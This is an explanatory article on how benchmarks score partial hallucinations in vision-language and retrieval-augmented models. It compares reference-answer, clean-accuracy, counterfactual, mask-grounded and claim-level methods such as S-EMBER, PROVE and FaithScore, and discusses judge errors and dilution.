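A real judge may do somewhat better than this, because it can use its own knowledge to accept an obviously true detail. But results from Huang and colleagues' benchmark suggest that the problem is still serious when models write at length. Their judge also compares a model's written reasoning with a list of reference steps. Only about 40 percent of GPT-5's steps were correct and relevant by this comparison, although it scored 94 out of 100 for avoiding hallucinations. The hallucination score covers only points the researchers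 listed in advance, so it doesn't prove that the other steps were true. But a rule that treated every unlisted step as a hallucination would count most of GPT-5's reasoning as hallucinated.

Researchers can correct for this by comparing a random sample of the marked responses with the photographs. If the judge marks 200 responses and 10 of the 40 sampled contain a false detail, the best estimate is that about 50 of the 200 do. Researchers should also check a sample of the unmarked responses, including the "Redundant" ones, since a response with a false detail like the forked tail would be among them.

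## Scores that require a correct answer without unsupported detail

Researchers can separate added details from other failures by grading every response under two rules, a tolerant one that allows added details and a strict one that doesn't. A response that passes only the tolerant rule has a correct core answer with added detail, so the difference between the two accuracy figures is the share of responses that may contain partial hallucinations.

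S-EMBER, the smart-glasses benchmark that Wang and colleagues at Meta published in July 2026, applies this method to 9,448 questions. The team collected 388 hours of first-person video from 613 people. Annotators watched each video as if it were live and asked about things that had already happened, such as where the wearer last had an object. A model receives the video only up to the moment of the question and answers in one or two sentences.

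Each question has three reference answers by different writers: a short one, a medium one and a long one that includes the surrounding context. The judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash, compares the response with all three but doesn't see the video. Its verdicts produce two figures:

- Overall accuracy is the share of responses that match at least one reference answer and don't contradict the known facts.
- Clean accuracy is the share that meet this standard and also contain no detail beyond the three reference answers combined.

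Suppose someone asks "Where did I last have my keys?" The short reference answer is "on the kitchen counter". The medium one adds "next to the kettle", and the long one adds that this was after the wearer took off a coat. The video also shows a blue mug beside the keys, which no reference answer mentions. It does not show a newspaper. Under the written definitions, the judge should grade these hypothetical responses as follows.

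| Response | Added detail | Counts towards overall accuracy? | Counts towards clean accuracy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "On the kitchen counter" | None | Yes | Yes |
| "On the kitchen counter, next to the kettle" | True and listed | Yes | Yes |
| "On the kitchen counter, next to a blue mug" | True but unlisted | Yes | No |
| "On the kitchen counter, next to a newspaper" | False and unlisted | Yes | No |
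| "On the kitchen counter, before you took off your coat" | Contradicts a reference answer | No | No |

The long reference answer protects true details such as the kettle, but the mug and the newspaper still get the same result.

### How often accepted answers contained a flagged detail

Since a partial hallucination needs a correct core answer, the useful figure is a share of the accepted answers:

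share of accepted answers with a flagged detail = (overall accuracy − clean accuracy) ÷ overall accuracy.

The table gives this share, calculated from the published accuracies, next to the share of all answers, right or wrong, that the judge flagged.

| System | Overall accuracy | Clean accuracy | Accepted answers flagged | All answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.8 | 42.9 | 10% | 40% |
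| GPT-5.4 | 37.9 | 23.8 | 37% | 59% |
| Text model reading frame captions | 32.3 | 23.0 | 29% | 54% |
| Qwen3VL-32B | 30.3 | 24.3 | 20% | 46% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 25.7 | 25.5 | under 1% | 25% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 18.4 | 16.6 | 10% | 47% |
| GPT-4o without the video | 5.2 | 2.7 | 48% | 82% |

More than a third of GPT-5.4's accepted answers contained something the judge couldn't find in the reference answers. These made up 14 percent of all its answers, compared with at most about 4 percent in HalluScore, the text-only Arabic benchmark.

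Under the stricter rule, GPT-5.4 falls from second place to fourth and InternVL3.5 rises from fifth to second. GPT-5.4 is 12 points ahead of InternVL3.5 on overall accuracy but almost 2 points behind on clean accuracy. Gemini stays first, and its lead over second place grows from 10 points to 17. The order of second to fifth place on clean accuracy is less certain, because those four systems are within 2.5 points of one another and sampling error alone is about ±0.9 points for each.

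The systems also saw different amounts of video. The open models received 128 frames, but the platform that served GPT-5.4 accepted only 50 images per request, and Gemini sampled one frame per second. Wang and colleagues therefore treat the GPT-5.4 and Gemini results as reference points, not a controlled comparison. Newer models have since appeared, and *Code-Interactive Visual Reasoning for Financial Candlestick Understanding* (2026), a study of questions about price charts, uses GPT-5.6 as its judge.

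The flag rate across all answers is a poor substitute for the rate among accepted answers. Gemini's overall rate is 40 percent, but accepted answers account for only 5 of those 40 points, and the rest come from answers that were wrong anyway. InternVL3.5 is an extreme case, with flags on about a third of its rejected answers but almost none of its accepted ones. Wang and colleagues describe the model as conservative. Very short answers could produce the same pattern, since a correct response that gives only the core answer has no extra detail to flag.

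### True details flagged and false ones missed

The gap between the two accuracies can overstate the number of partial hallucinations, because the judge flags true details that nobody wrote down. It can also understate the number, because the judge rejects the whole response if an added detail contradicts a reference answer. The clearest partial hallucinations are then counted as wrong answers.

Two unknown quantities would correct the calculation. Let *q* be the share of flagged, accepted answers whose extra detail really is unsupported by the video. Let *c* be the percentage of all answers that had a correct core but were rejected because of a contradictory addition. Among answers with a correct core, the share of partial hallucinations is then

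(*q* × (overall − clean) + *c*) ÷ (overall + *c*).

The simple ratio assumes that *q* is 1 and *c* is 0, which gives 37 percent for GPT-5.4. If half of the flagged answers contained only true details, the figure would fall to 19 percent. If every flag were right and another 3 percent of all answers had a correct core with a contradictory addition, it would rise to 42 percent. The corrected formula still leaves out false details that the judge failed to flag.

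Wang and colleagues argue that a model's true accuracy lies between the overall and clean figures. If "true accuracy" means the share of responses with a correct core and no false detail, this follows from the definitions, as long as the judge applies them correctly. But the true figure could be anywhere in the interval, which is 14 points wide for GPT-5.4.

Clean accuracy depends on the judge flagging the right details, and its reliability at this is also uncertain. Wang and colleagues tested the judge on 600 pairs of human answers, but only for whether it could tell right answers from wrong ones. In half of the pairs, it had to accept one correct answer using another as the reference, and in the other half it had to reject a wrong answer. It was right 96.2 percent of the time. Accuracy was lowest, at 85.4 percent, for questions about where an object had been, although only 48 pairs were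 of this kind.

The flagging instructions are also inconsistent. As described earlier, the judge may accept the blue car "parked on the street", but under the same prompt it must mark "blue car on the left side" correct and flag the location as a hallucination. Both responses add a position that the reference, "blue car", neither mentions nor rules out. A judge that generalises from the first example will flag far fewer details than one that generalises from the second, which would change clean accuracy without affecting overall accuracy.

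The human results don't help to calibrate the flag. Wang and colleagues report that people scored 91.4 percent on both accuracies, with a hallucination rate of zero. The 91.4 percent is the share of written answers that reviewers verified as correct, and those answers also served as references. The zero therefore seems to result from the method rather than measure how often people add a false detail.

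A better check would use the long human answers as test responses and only the short and medium ones as references. If reviewers had verified every detail in the long answers, any detail the judge flagged would be a false alarm. The 300 pairs of correct answers in the existing test have nearly this form, so counting the flags on them would give a first estimate of the false-alarm rate. Researchers could then insert one false detail into each long answer and measure how often the judge misses it. Wang and colleagues have released the videos and questions for non-commercial research, so other teams could compare a sample of flagged details with the footage.

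### Correct answers that the video does not support

*Beneath the Scores* (Gong, Sun and Liu, 2026) reports even higher figures for a different problem, correct answers that lack sufficient visual support. The study examined three systems that answer questions about long videos, using DR.V, a diagnostic tool that checks the claims in an answer against sampled frames. Between 42 and 65 percent of the correct answers, depending on the system, lacked sufficient support.

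Some of these may be partial hallucinations, but a correct answer with no added detail can also lack support if the system guessed or if the relevant moment fell between the sampled frames. The figures therefore don't measure how often systems add false details. *Journey Before Destination* (2025) describes a related problem in written reasoning, where a model can invent objects or attributes in its intermediate steps and still reach the right answer.

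Gong and colleagues also found that their measure stopped working on CG-Bench, where systems gave long answers about long videos and every system had a DR.V hallucination rate near 100 percent. When the researchers gave the systems the part of the video that contained the evidence instead of a random part of equal length, accuracy rose by about 17 points, but the hallucination rate barely changed. Their likely explanation is that an answer with many claims, checked against only a few frames, almost always contains at least one claim that the checker can't confirm.

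They recommend testing any hallucination score against a change that is known to affect the model. S-EMBER includes a similar experiment. Wang and colleagues kept the budget at 128 frames but took half of them from around the correct moment:

| Model | Frames | Overall accuracy | Clean accuracy | Accepted answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3VL-32B | Evenly spaced | 30.3 | 24.3 | 20% |
| Qwen3VL-32B | Half near the evidence | 38.4 | 30.3 | 21% |
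| InternVL3.5-38B | Evenly spaced | 25.7 | 25.5 | under 1% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | Half near the evidence | 30.8 | 30.6 | under 1% |

Better evidence produced more correct answers but didn't reduce the share of those answers with a flagged detail. The models may add details regardless of how clearly the evidence shows the relevant moment. Or the added details may also have become more accurate, and the judge would still have flagged them because they weren't in the reference answers. The large differences between models show that the score hasn't saturated as DR.V did on CG-Bench, but not whether it measures false details or just extra ones.

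### Accepting a false statement after a true one

Researchers can show a model a false detail instead of waiting for it to produce one. For *Once Correct, Still Wrong*, Mousi, Dalvi and colleagues (2026) built 9,990 items from photographs taken in 17 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. Each item has one true statement and two false but culturally plausible ones. For a photograph of a khanjar, a traditional curved dagger, the false statements are that it is a ceremonial sword for dances and that it is a hunting knife. The model judges each statement separately as true or false.

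Their counterfactual hallucination rate (CFHR) considers only the items for which the model accepted the true statement:

CFHR = (*A* − *B*) ÷ *A*,

where *A* is the share of items with the true statement accepted, and *B* is the share with the true statement accepted and both false ones rejected. If a model accepts the true statement for 90 of 100 items but gets all three statements right for only 72, its CFHR is (90 − 72) ÷ 90 = 20 percent. The formula has the same structure as the share calculated from the S-EMBER accuracies. In both, the denominator leaves out failures in which the model never had the right answer.

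The table shows the results when the models answered only "true" or "false".

| Model | CFHR, English | CFHR, Modern Standard Arabic | CFHR, Arabic dialects | True statements accepted, dialects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 10% | 14% | 17% | 88% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 19% | 30% | 32% | 93% |
| Fanar-Oryx | 12% | 14% | 15% | 71% |
| AIN | 14% | 55% | 79% | 97% |

AIN's accuracy on true statements in dialect is nearly perfect, but mostly because it accepts most statements, including 62 percent of the false ones. Random guessing would give a CFHR of 75 percent, since a guesser would reject both false statements only a quarter of the time. Fanar-Oryx has the lowest CFHR in dialect partly because it rejects more statements, both true and false. CFHR therefore has to be read together with accuracy on the true statements, as Mousi and colleagues point out.

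Asking for the answer before the evidence lowered CFHR or left it unchanged in every comparison with the plain true-or-false prompt. In Modern Standard Arabic, AIN's rate was 55 percent with the plain prompt, 35 percent when it answered first and 66 percent when it had to reason first. Mousi and colleagues conclude that reasoning first consistently increases these errors, but Gemma-3-27B's rate was lowest with reasoning first in English, Modern Standard Arabic and the dialects.

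Some of the measured errors may come from flaws in the data. Language models wrote the statements, and two annotators who checked a sample agreed only 78 percent of the time on whether the photograph supported a statement. Machine translation produced the dialect versions, so awkward wording could explain part of the increase there.

CFHR also differs from a measure of partial hallucination because it tests whether a model accepts a false statement someone else wrote, not whether the model adds one to its own answer. Either can happen without the other. A model might accept "ceremonial sword" when asked but never use the phrase in its own description, and LLaVA-1.5 rejected the clock that it had added to its own description. CFHR is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the rate of false additions.

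The false statements also replace the core answer instead of adding to it. A better test for partial hallucinations would keep the core answer fixed and vary the added detail, with statements such as "The bird is black and white with orange feet" and "The bird is black and white with yellow dots". This would show whether a model detects a partial hallucination, but still not how often it writes one.

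### Scoring the answer together with the image evidence

A test can also ask a model to mark the part of the image that supports its answer. *VISTAQA* (Nasr Azadani, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has 1,157 questions, each with a reference answer and a reference mask, the exact set of pixels that contains the evidence. For 314 of the questions, the correct mask is empty because the thing asked about is absent or the image doesn't show enough to give an answer.

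Their score, GROVE, combines two parts. The answer score *a* is 1 if a text-only judge accepts the answer and 0 if it doesn't. The mask score *m* measures how well the marked regions overlap with the reference regions. For a single region, it is the area that the two masks share divided by the area that either one covers. If the number of regions differs, the total overlap is divided by the larger number, so both missing and extra regions lower the score. The score for one response is

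√(max(*a*, 0.1) × max(*m*, 0.1)),

and GROVE is the average over all responses, usually multiplied by 100. The minimum of 0.1 stops a failure on one part from reducing the score to zero. A correct answer with a perfect mask scores 1, a correct answer with a completely wrong mask scores 0.32, and a response that fails on both scores 0.1. A system that gets everything wrong therefore has a GROVE score of 10, not 0.

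The best system, GPT-5.4 Thinking combined with a program that draws the masks, scored 45.5. Gemini 3 with the same program gave the most correct answers, 62.3 percent, but scored 39.6 because its masks were less accurate. Separate averages for answers and masks can't show whether a system gets both right on the same question. GROVE partly fixes this by combining the answer and mask scores for each response before averaging.

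But GROVE doesn't test added details. Suppose a model answers "black and white with yellow dots" and marks the bird perfectly. The mask score is 1 because the mask shows only where the evidence is. The judge's instructions don't mention additions, but they require the response to mean the same as the reference answer. A judge could therefore accept the dots, for a score of 1, or reject them, for a score of 0.32. It could likewise accept or reject the true detail about orange feet.

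The score thus penalizes extra regions but not necessarily extra words. Marking the bird perfectly but also marking an irrelevant branch halves the mask score and lowers the total to 0.71. Mentioning the branch without marking it doesn't lower the score if the judge accepts the answer. The judge agreed well with people on 250 responses (0.84, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), but that check covered overall correctness, not added details.

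### Hallucination rates beside recall

Text-based systems that answer from retrieved passages have an advantage here, because a language model can read the evidence directly. In their October 2026 study of such systems, Jia and colleagues report recall together with an answer hallucination rate (AHR):

AHR = answers with at least one claim that the passages don't support ÷ all answers.

The judge, GPT-4o-mini, receives the question, the passages and the system's answer, but no reference answer. If a passage gives the number of rivets in the Eiffel Tower, a response that adds that number counts as supported, even if the reference answer is just "1889". The table shows both measures for systems built on the model Qwen3-8B.

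| System | Recall | AHR |
|---|---|---|
| Basic retrieval | 32.0 | 51.3 |
| Basic retrieval with extra training | 37.2 | 53.1 |
| MMOA-RAG | 46.0 | 32.0 |
| RAG-DDR | 47.2 | 32.5 |
| Jia and colleagues' system | 48.1 | 21.2 |

Recall alone would miss much of the difference between the systems. The last system's recall is only 2 points higher than MMOA-RAG's, but its hallucination rate is 11 points lower. Extra training raised the recall of basic retrieval by 5 points, but its hallucination rate also rose slightly.

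Jia and colleagues rechecked two versions of the new system with a second judge, Qwen2.5-7B. The rates were similar, at 21.1 percent instead of 21.2 for one version and 24.1 percent instead of 27.7 for the other. The two judges may still have disagreed about individual answers.

AHR counts wrong answers as well as correct ones, so it isn't a rate of partial hallucination, and reporting accuracy beside it isn't enough to determine that rate. If *A* percent of answers are correct and *H* percent contain an unsupported claim, the percentage that are both can be anything from *A* + *H* − 100 (or 0, if that is negative) up to the smaller of *A* and *H*. On S-EMBER, 37.9 percent of GPT-5.4's answers were accepted and 58.9 percent were flagged, so the overlap could be anywhere from 0 to 37.9 percent. The actual overlap, 14.2 percent, is known only because S-EMBER also reports clean accuracy.

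*Code-Interactive Visual Reasoning for Financial Candlestick Understanding* uses a similar rate for images. GPT-5.6 checks each response against the original chart and flags it if a specific supporting claim contradicts the chart or has no evidence behind it. Claims that the tested model has withdrawn don't count, and neither do miscalculations based on correct observations. GPT-5.6 graded 1,200 responses from each of five model configurations. Splitting the overall hallucination rate by whether the final answer was correct would give an estimate of partial hallucination, without penalising true details that a reference answer left out.

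## Checking each claim against a full description or the image

Several research teams avoid the limits of a short reference answer by checking responses against a much fuller description or against the image itself. One response can mix true and false statements, so they usually check each statement separately, in four steps:

1. A language model splits the response into claims, each of which can be true or false by itself.
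2. A program or another model looks for evidence about each claim.
3. Each claim gets a label: supported, contradicted or undetermined.
4. A formula turns the labels into a score. The most common one is precision, here meaning the share of claims that the evidence supports.

The precision score depends partly on how finely a model splits the response into claims. If the response is "The bird is black and white with yellow dots" and the bird has no dots, one model might extract five claims: there is a bird, it is partly black, it is partly white, it has dots, and the dots are yellow. The last two are false, so precision is 3 ÷ 5 = 60 percent. Another model might treat the yellow dots as a single claim, which gives 3 ÷ 4 = 75 percent.

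### From objects to facts

An early method of this kind is CHAIR, which Rohrbach and colleagues calculated from their combined list of objects. It measures the share of named objects that are absent from the image and the share of captions that name at least one absent object. The caption with the nonexistent bench names three objects, one of them absent, so its share of absent objects is 0.33.

CHAIR can't check colours, counts or positions. *FAITHSCORE* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2023) measured how much CHAIR leaves out. In answers from two early vision-language models, CHAIR found an average of 2.4 objects per answer, while human annotators counted 11.3 facts.

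Their own score, FaithScore, covers the other facts too, and it needs no reference answer. ChatGPT cuts the answer at its punctuation marks and separates descriptions of the image from analysis, such as explanations. It then breaks the descriptions into single facts, and a vision-language model decides whether each fact is right according to the image. The score is

FaithScore = facts that the checker accepts ÷ all extracted facts.

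In one example, a model has to say what is unusual about a photograph. It correctly answers that a man is ironing clothes on a car, but says he is on the front of the car instead of the back. Four of the five extracted facts are right, so the answer scores 80 percent.

FaithScore's correlation with human ratings was 0.48, compared with 0.17 for CHAIR and −0.09 for ROUGE-L. This is a clear improvement, but the agreement is still only moderate.

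Separating description from analysis also means that false details in the analysis go unchecked and don't affect the score. Jing and colleagues give the example "The image features a white bird, which is likely a swan". They class the second half as analysis, so the guess about the species is never checked. Analysis made up nearly half of the pieces in their annotated answers.

### PROVE and its scene graphs

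*Trust but Verify* (Prabhu, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2025) introduces PROVE, a benchmark of about 10,600 questions that uses both a long description and the image. It draws on 5,000 photographs with detailed human captions averaging 136 words. Each photograph has a scene graph, a structured list of what the caption mentions. An entry can be an object ("puppy"), an attribute ("puppy, breed: labradoodle") or a relation between two objects ("puppy, on, rug"). The graphs average about 41 entries.

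GPT-4o wrote 10 to 15 questions and answers for each photograph. For each question, it also wrote a short program that looks up the answer in the scene graph. For "What color are the planes on the concrete?", the program finds the planes and returns "blue and white".

The researchers discarded a question if its program failed (18.3 percent of cases) or returned a different answer (9.8 percent). Further filters removed about half of what remained. When people checked 170 of the final questions, they judged 98.2 percent of the answers correct.

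These programs check the questions, not the responses. To grade a response, Llama 3.1 turns both the response and the reference answer into lists of entries like those in the scene graph. Let

- *R* be the entries from the response,
- *A* be the entries from the reference answer, leaving out any that the question already contains,
- *C* be the entries from the full caption,
- sim(*x*, *y*) be the similarity in meaning between two entries, according to an embedding model, and
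- *p*(*r*) be the probability, according to an image checker, that the photograph shows entry *r*.

The two scores are

helpfulness = number of entries *a* in *A* for which the highest sim(*a*, *r*) over all *r* in *R* exceeds 0.75 ÷ number of entries in *A*

truthfulness = number of entries *r* in *R* for which either the highest sim(*r*, *c*) over all *c* in *C* or *p*(*r*) exceeds 0.75 ÷ number of entries in *R*.

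Helpfulness is recall, the share of the reference answer's content that the response includes. Truthfulness is precision, the share of the response's entries that either the caption or the image supports. True details missing from the caption can therefore still count if the image supports them.

### Four labradoodle puppies

Prabhu and colleagues illustrate the method with the question "How many puppies are in the image?" The reference answer is "four", and a model answers "There are four labradoodle puppies". The breed is correct, but a text-only judge gives the response 1 out of 5 because it is given only a short caption about four puppies on a light blue rug, which doesn't specify the breed.

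PROVE's full caption does mention the breed. The response yields three entries (puppy, count: 4, breed: labradoodle), all true. The table adds three invented responses and assumes that extraction and matching work perfectly.

| Response | True entries | Helpfulness | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There are four labradoodle puppies" | 3 of 3 | 100% | 100% |
| "There are four beagle puppies" | 2 of 3 | 100% | 67% |
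| "There are five labradoodle puppies" | 2 of 3 | 0% | 67% |
| "There are four beagle puppies on a light blue rug" | 5 of 6 | 100% | 83% |

PROVE distinguishes the true breed from the false one, which the judge with the short caption couldn't do. But the truthfulness score alone doesn't identify a partial hallucination, because a false breed and a false count both give 67 percent. The sign of a partial hallucination is full helpfulness with truthfulness below 100 percent. The published results average each score separately over all questions, so they don't show how often this combination occurs.

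Matching by similarity adds the risk that a false entry will match a true one because their meanings are close. In a published example, a pocket watch shows 8:30 and GPT-4o answers 10:10, but the response still scores 73.7 for helpfulness and 75.3 for truthfulness. These scores look like averages of raw similarity without the 0.75 cut-off, since such a short answer has too few entries to produce those percentages by counting matches. Still, they suggest that a wrong time can come close to the cut-off. "Poodle" might also pass as a match for "labradoodle".

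### Are more helpful models less truthful?

Prabhu and colleagues tested 12 models, all of which newer ones have since overtaken. These are some of the results:

| Model | Helpfulness | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.9 | 85.7 |
| InternVL2-26B | 54.6 | 82.2 |
| InternVL2-8B | 53.9 | 84.6 |
| Pixtral-12B | 52.1 | 86.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 50.9 | 87.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 50.7 | 84.0 |
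| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 50.5 | 87.3 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 45.7 | 82.8 |

The paper reports that more helpful models often hallucinate more. For example, GPT-4o is the most helpful model but is less truthful than the much older LLaVA-1.5, and InternVL2-26B ranks second for helpfulness but last for truthfulness.

Across all 12 models, however, the correlation between the two scores is only 0.1, whereas a general trade-off would make it negative. It also depends heavily on Qwen2-VL, which does badly on both scores. Without that model, the correlation calculated from the published figures is about −0.25. The results therefore show that more helpful models weren't reliably more truthful, but not that they were generally less truthful.

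Splitting the results by question type gives somewhat better evidence that adding detail introduces errors. On targeted questions, such as the colour of a bicycle, GPT-4o scored 1.0 point lower than LLaVA-1.5-7B on truthfulness. On requests to describe something, which leave more room for added details, it scored 2.6 points lower. GPT-4o scored 7 to 8 points higher on helpfulness for both types. But this compares only two models, which differ in many ways besides answer length.

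The rankings also changed with the scoring method. In a preprint of the same study, Prabhu, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2024) used a different image checker and no cut-off. Gemini 1.5 Flash ranked fifth of 13 models for truthfulness in the preprint but ninth of 12 in the later version.

The preprint also includes a control, a text-only model that received, instead of the photograph, the full caption used to build the scene graph. Its truthfulness was still only 85.6. The model may have added some false details, but part of the shortfall probably comes from the scoring, so a truthfulness of 85 percent doesn't mean that 15 percent of a model's claims are false.

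### Agreement with people

To validate PROVE's scores, people rated responses from four models as helpful or unhelpful, and as fully false, partially false or fully true. PROVE's helpfulness score had a correlation of 0.81 with these ratings, and its truthfulness score 0.57. Both were much higher than the correlations for the best language-model judges in the comparison, which were 0.58 for helpfulness and 0.32 for truthfulness. But PROVE's truthfulness score, the one that matters for false details, is clearly less reliable than its helpfulness score.

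The researchers traced part of the problem to the image checker, Grounding DINO, a model that locates the thing a phrase names. With the checker, the truthfulness score was 11 percent too high on average, mainly because the checker accepted false entries. Without it, the score was 15 percent too low because checking against the caption alone rejected too many true details, and the score's correlation with the human ratings fell to 0.39.

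The 12 models' truthfulness scores span only about 5 points, so an error of 11 percent is large. The error wouldn't affect the ranking if it were the same for every model, but a model that adds many details missing from the caption has more of its claims checked against the image, so it probably gets more undeserved credit.

HalFscore avoids the lenient image checker by using only a description. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PerturboLLaVA*, introduced it for long captions and tested it on 1,000 images with dense human annotations. GPT-4o turns the model's caption and the annotation into graphs and compares them. Chen and colleagues describe hallucinations as concepts that contradict the annotation, but their formula is

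precision = concepts in both graphs ÷ concepts in the model's graph = 1 − hallucinated concepts ÷ concepts in the model's graph.

The two sides are equal only if every concept missing from the annotation counts as hallucinated. So a true detail that the annotation omits still lowers the score, though this happens less often than with a short reference answer.

### Claims that the evidence doesn't settle

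Claim-based scores inherit the disagreement about plausible but unverifiable details. The table compares how they handle them.

| Method | Evidence | Treatment of undetermined claims |
|---|---|---|
| FaithScore | The image | The checker has to accept or reject them |
| HalFscore | Dense human annotation | Count as hallucinations |
| PROVE | Detailed caption or the image | Lower truthfulness, like false claims |
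| MM-RAGChecker | Retrieved images and texts | Count as hallucinations, but contradicted claims do not |
| MiRAGE | Source documents or a reference text | Count as unsupported |
| UniHall claim scores | Reference answers, instructions, outside knowledge and visual facts | "Unsupported" claims count as hallucinations, "unverifiable" ones do not |

MM-RAGChecker is the claim checker in *MRAG-Suite*, which evaluates systems that search for images and texts before they answer. By default, it compares each claim with up to three retrieved images and three texts. It labels the claim supported if any of them supports it, contradicted if none supports it but at least one contradicts it, and undetermined otherwise.

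In one sample, a model correctly answers that a dog is catching a frisbee but invents the dog's colour and breed. The checker rightly flags only those two invented details.

The summary figures are less satisfactory because they have no category for contradicted claims. The hallucination rate is the share of undetermined claims, and "faithfulness" is the share of supported ones. If a response has three supported claims, one undetermined and one contradicted, its hallucination rate is 20 percent, even though two of its five claims are faulty. A model that clearly misdescribes the image could therefore get a lower hallucination rate than one that adds plausible guesses.

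Some of the published figures also conflict with the formulas. On the Visual-RAG questions, Claude 3.5 has a hallucination rate of 85.1 percent and a faithfulness of 39.5 percent. These add up to more than 100 percent, which is impossible if each claim has only one label.

A checker that accepts a claim if any retrieved item supports it can also accept false details that came from the retrieved items. If a photograph of a spotted look-alike led the model to add the yellow dots, the checker would accept them because of the same photograph.

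MiRAGE evaluates longer texts, such as articles that a system writes from a collection of videos. Martin, Walden and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing Through the MIRAGE*, designed it to check claims against either the source documents or a human-written reference text. Using the reference text takes less compute because no model has to process the videos. But Martin and colleagues acknowledge that this method penalises true claims that the reference text omits.

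They tested both versions of MiRAGE on articles that three systems had written about ten topics. People watched the videos and judged whether they supported each claim. MiRAGE's scores had a rank correlation of 0.73 with these judgments when it checked claims against the videos and −0.07 when it checked them against the reference text. With only three systems to rank, the exact figures are uncertain, but the large gap supports the argument that a text written for another purpose can't replace the evidence.

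People's ratings of the articles' general quality were also a poor guide to whether the videos supported the claims. Their rank correlation with the judgments of that support was only 0.12.

Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models*, use four labels instead of three. Their benchmark, UniHall, has 2,170 questions about images. ("Fuzzing" means automatically altering the questions and images to provoke errors.) Contradicted and unsupported claims count as hallucinations. Unverifiable claims don't, but they remain in the total:

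hallucination rate = (contradicted + unsupported claims) ÷ all claims.

A response with one supported and one contradicted claim has a hallucination rate of 50 percent. Adding two unverifiable claims lowers the rate to 25 percent, so a model could improve its score by adding claims that can't be checked. Excluding these claims from the total and reporting their number separately would prevent this.

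Zhou and colleagues calculate the rate in two ways, one with simpler language-processing tools and one with GPT-based judges that also grade severity. The first matched human labels on 64 percent of responses and the second on 62 percent. A GPT-based judge that gave each response a single overall score matched them on 80 percent. When the version without GPT flagged a response, people agreed about 46 percent of the time, a figure calculated from its published recall and F1.

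Zhou and colleagues suggest that people judge hallucination by overall impression. Checking many claims also gives a grader more chances to make a mistake. The annotators may also have overlooked some small false details, in which case part of the disagreement would support the claim scores. A list of the false claims that people found would help decide between these explanations.

### Errors in extraction and checking

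A claim-based score can be wrong before any checking starts, because the model that extracts the claims may miss, repeat or invent some. In a sample of 100 answers, Jing and colleagues found that ChatGPT had invented only 2 percent of the extracted facts. But their annotators also corrected missing, repeated and badly split facts. With the corrected facts, FaithScore's correlation with human ratings rose from 0.48 to 0.58.

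That improvement depended on a good image checker, because better extraction helps little if the checker can't separate true facts from false ones. With the weakest of the three checkers compared, correcting the facts left the correlation at about 0.32.

The best checker for FaithScore, LLaVA-1.5, judged 85 percent of facts correctly. This sounds adequate, but most claims in a typical response are true, so even a small rate of false alarms has a large effect. Let *x* be the share of claims that are false, *s* the share of false claims that the checker flags, and *e* the share of true claims that it flags by mistake. The share of all claims that it flags is then

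*f* = *sx* + *e*(1 − *x*).

Suppose the checker is right about 85 percent of both true and false claims, and 10 percent of the claims are false. It flags 0.085 + 0.135 = 22 percent of all claims, more than twice the true figure. Only 39 percent of its flags are right. Researchers who know *s* and *e* can correct the total with

*x* = (*f* − *e*) ÷ (*s* − *e*),

which gives (0.22 − 0.15) ÷ 0.70 = 10 percent. The correction doesn't show which flags are wrong, however, and the error rates may differ between models and between kinds of claim.

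Claims about video with sound are even harder to check. Martin and colleagues tested checkers on sets in which half of the claims were unsupported, so guessing would be right about half the time. The best checker for claims that required only the picture judged about 80 percent of them correctly, but the best for claims that required both picture and sound judged only 70 percent correctly. They call automatic verification a bottleneck for their method. Newer models may do better, but confirming that would require a new test.

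A checker can also share the weaknesses of the model it grades. LLaVA-1.5 was both the checker for FaithScore and one of the models tested, and it came first among the six open models in the main comparison. If LLaVA-1.5 mistakes a blurred patch for a bowl while writing an answer, it may make the same mistake while checking that answer. The evidence that it favoured its own answers is limited, since GPT-4V and Gemini scored higher, and LLaVA-1.5 can reject some of its own false details when asked about them directly. Grading the same responses with an unrelated checker would show how much the choice of checker affects the scores.

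### One false claim among many

Even with perfect extraction and checking, precision has a weakness that researchers sometimes call dilution. One false claim gives a precision of 0.5 in a response of two claims but 0.9 in a response of ten, although either response could mislead a reader.

The responses about beagle puppies show the same effect. Mentioning the light blue rug raised truthfulness from 67 to 83 percent, although the breed was still wrong. Trivial claims count as much as informative ones. PROVE gives a response credit for saying that there is a puppy, and FaithScore's example facts include "There is a desk". A model can therefore raise its precision by adding claims that are unlikely to be wrong.

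This matters when comparing models. The table shows three invented models that each give 100 responses.

| Model | Claims per response | False claims | Average precision | Responses with any false claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | One in each of 20 responses | 0.90 | 20% |
| B | 10 | One in each of 80 responses | 0.92 | 80% |
| C | 10 | All ten in each of 8 responses | 0.92 | 8% |

Model B has slightly higher precision than model A but gives four times as many responses with a false claim. Models B and C have the same precision, yet if every false claim from model B is an added detail, 80 of its responses are partial hallucinations. Model C has no partial hallucinations because its eight responses with false claims also have a wrong core answer.

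Jing and colleagues recommend reporting average response length beside FaithScore because the score doesn't penalise a model for giving few facts. Length would also help to distinguish model A from model B, but not model B from model C, because B and C differ only in how their errors cluster.

Real results show a similar effect. Jing and colleagues also calculated the share of descriptive pieces that contain no false fact. On one set of questions, LLaVA scored higher than mPLUG-Owl when they counted single facts (84 to 72 percent) but lower when they counted whole pieces (70 to 73 percent). mPLUG-Owl's false facts were probably concentrated in fewer pieces.

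Zhou and colleagues treat the effect of length as a reason to prefer claim-level scores. Their response-level score can penalise wordy models such as Gemini, because one bad fragment may be enough to flag a long response. Gemini was not substantially more prone to fabrication than GPT by the claim-level scores. Both findings can be true, because precision estimates how likely a single claim is to be right, while the response-level rate estimates how often a user receives at least one false claim. A user who relies on the whole answer needs the response-level rate, even if it is high only because the model's answers are long.

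But the response-level rate is more vulnerable to checker errors. If a checker wrongly flags 2 percent of true claims, independently of one another, it will flag about 18 percent of responses that contain ten true claims (1 − 0.98¹⁰). If it wrongly flags 15 percent of true claims, it will flag about 80 percent of those responses.

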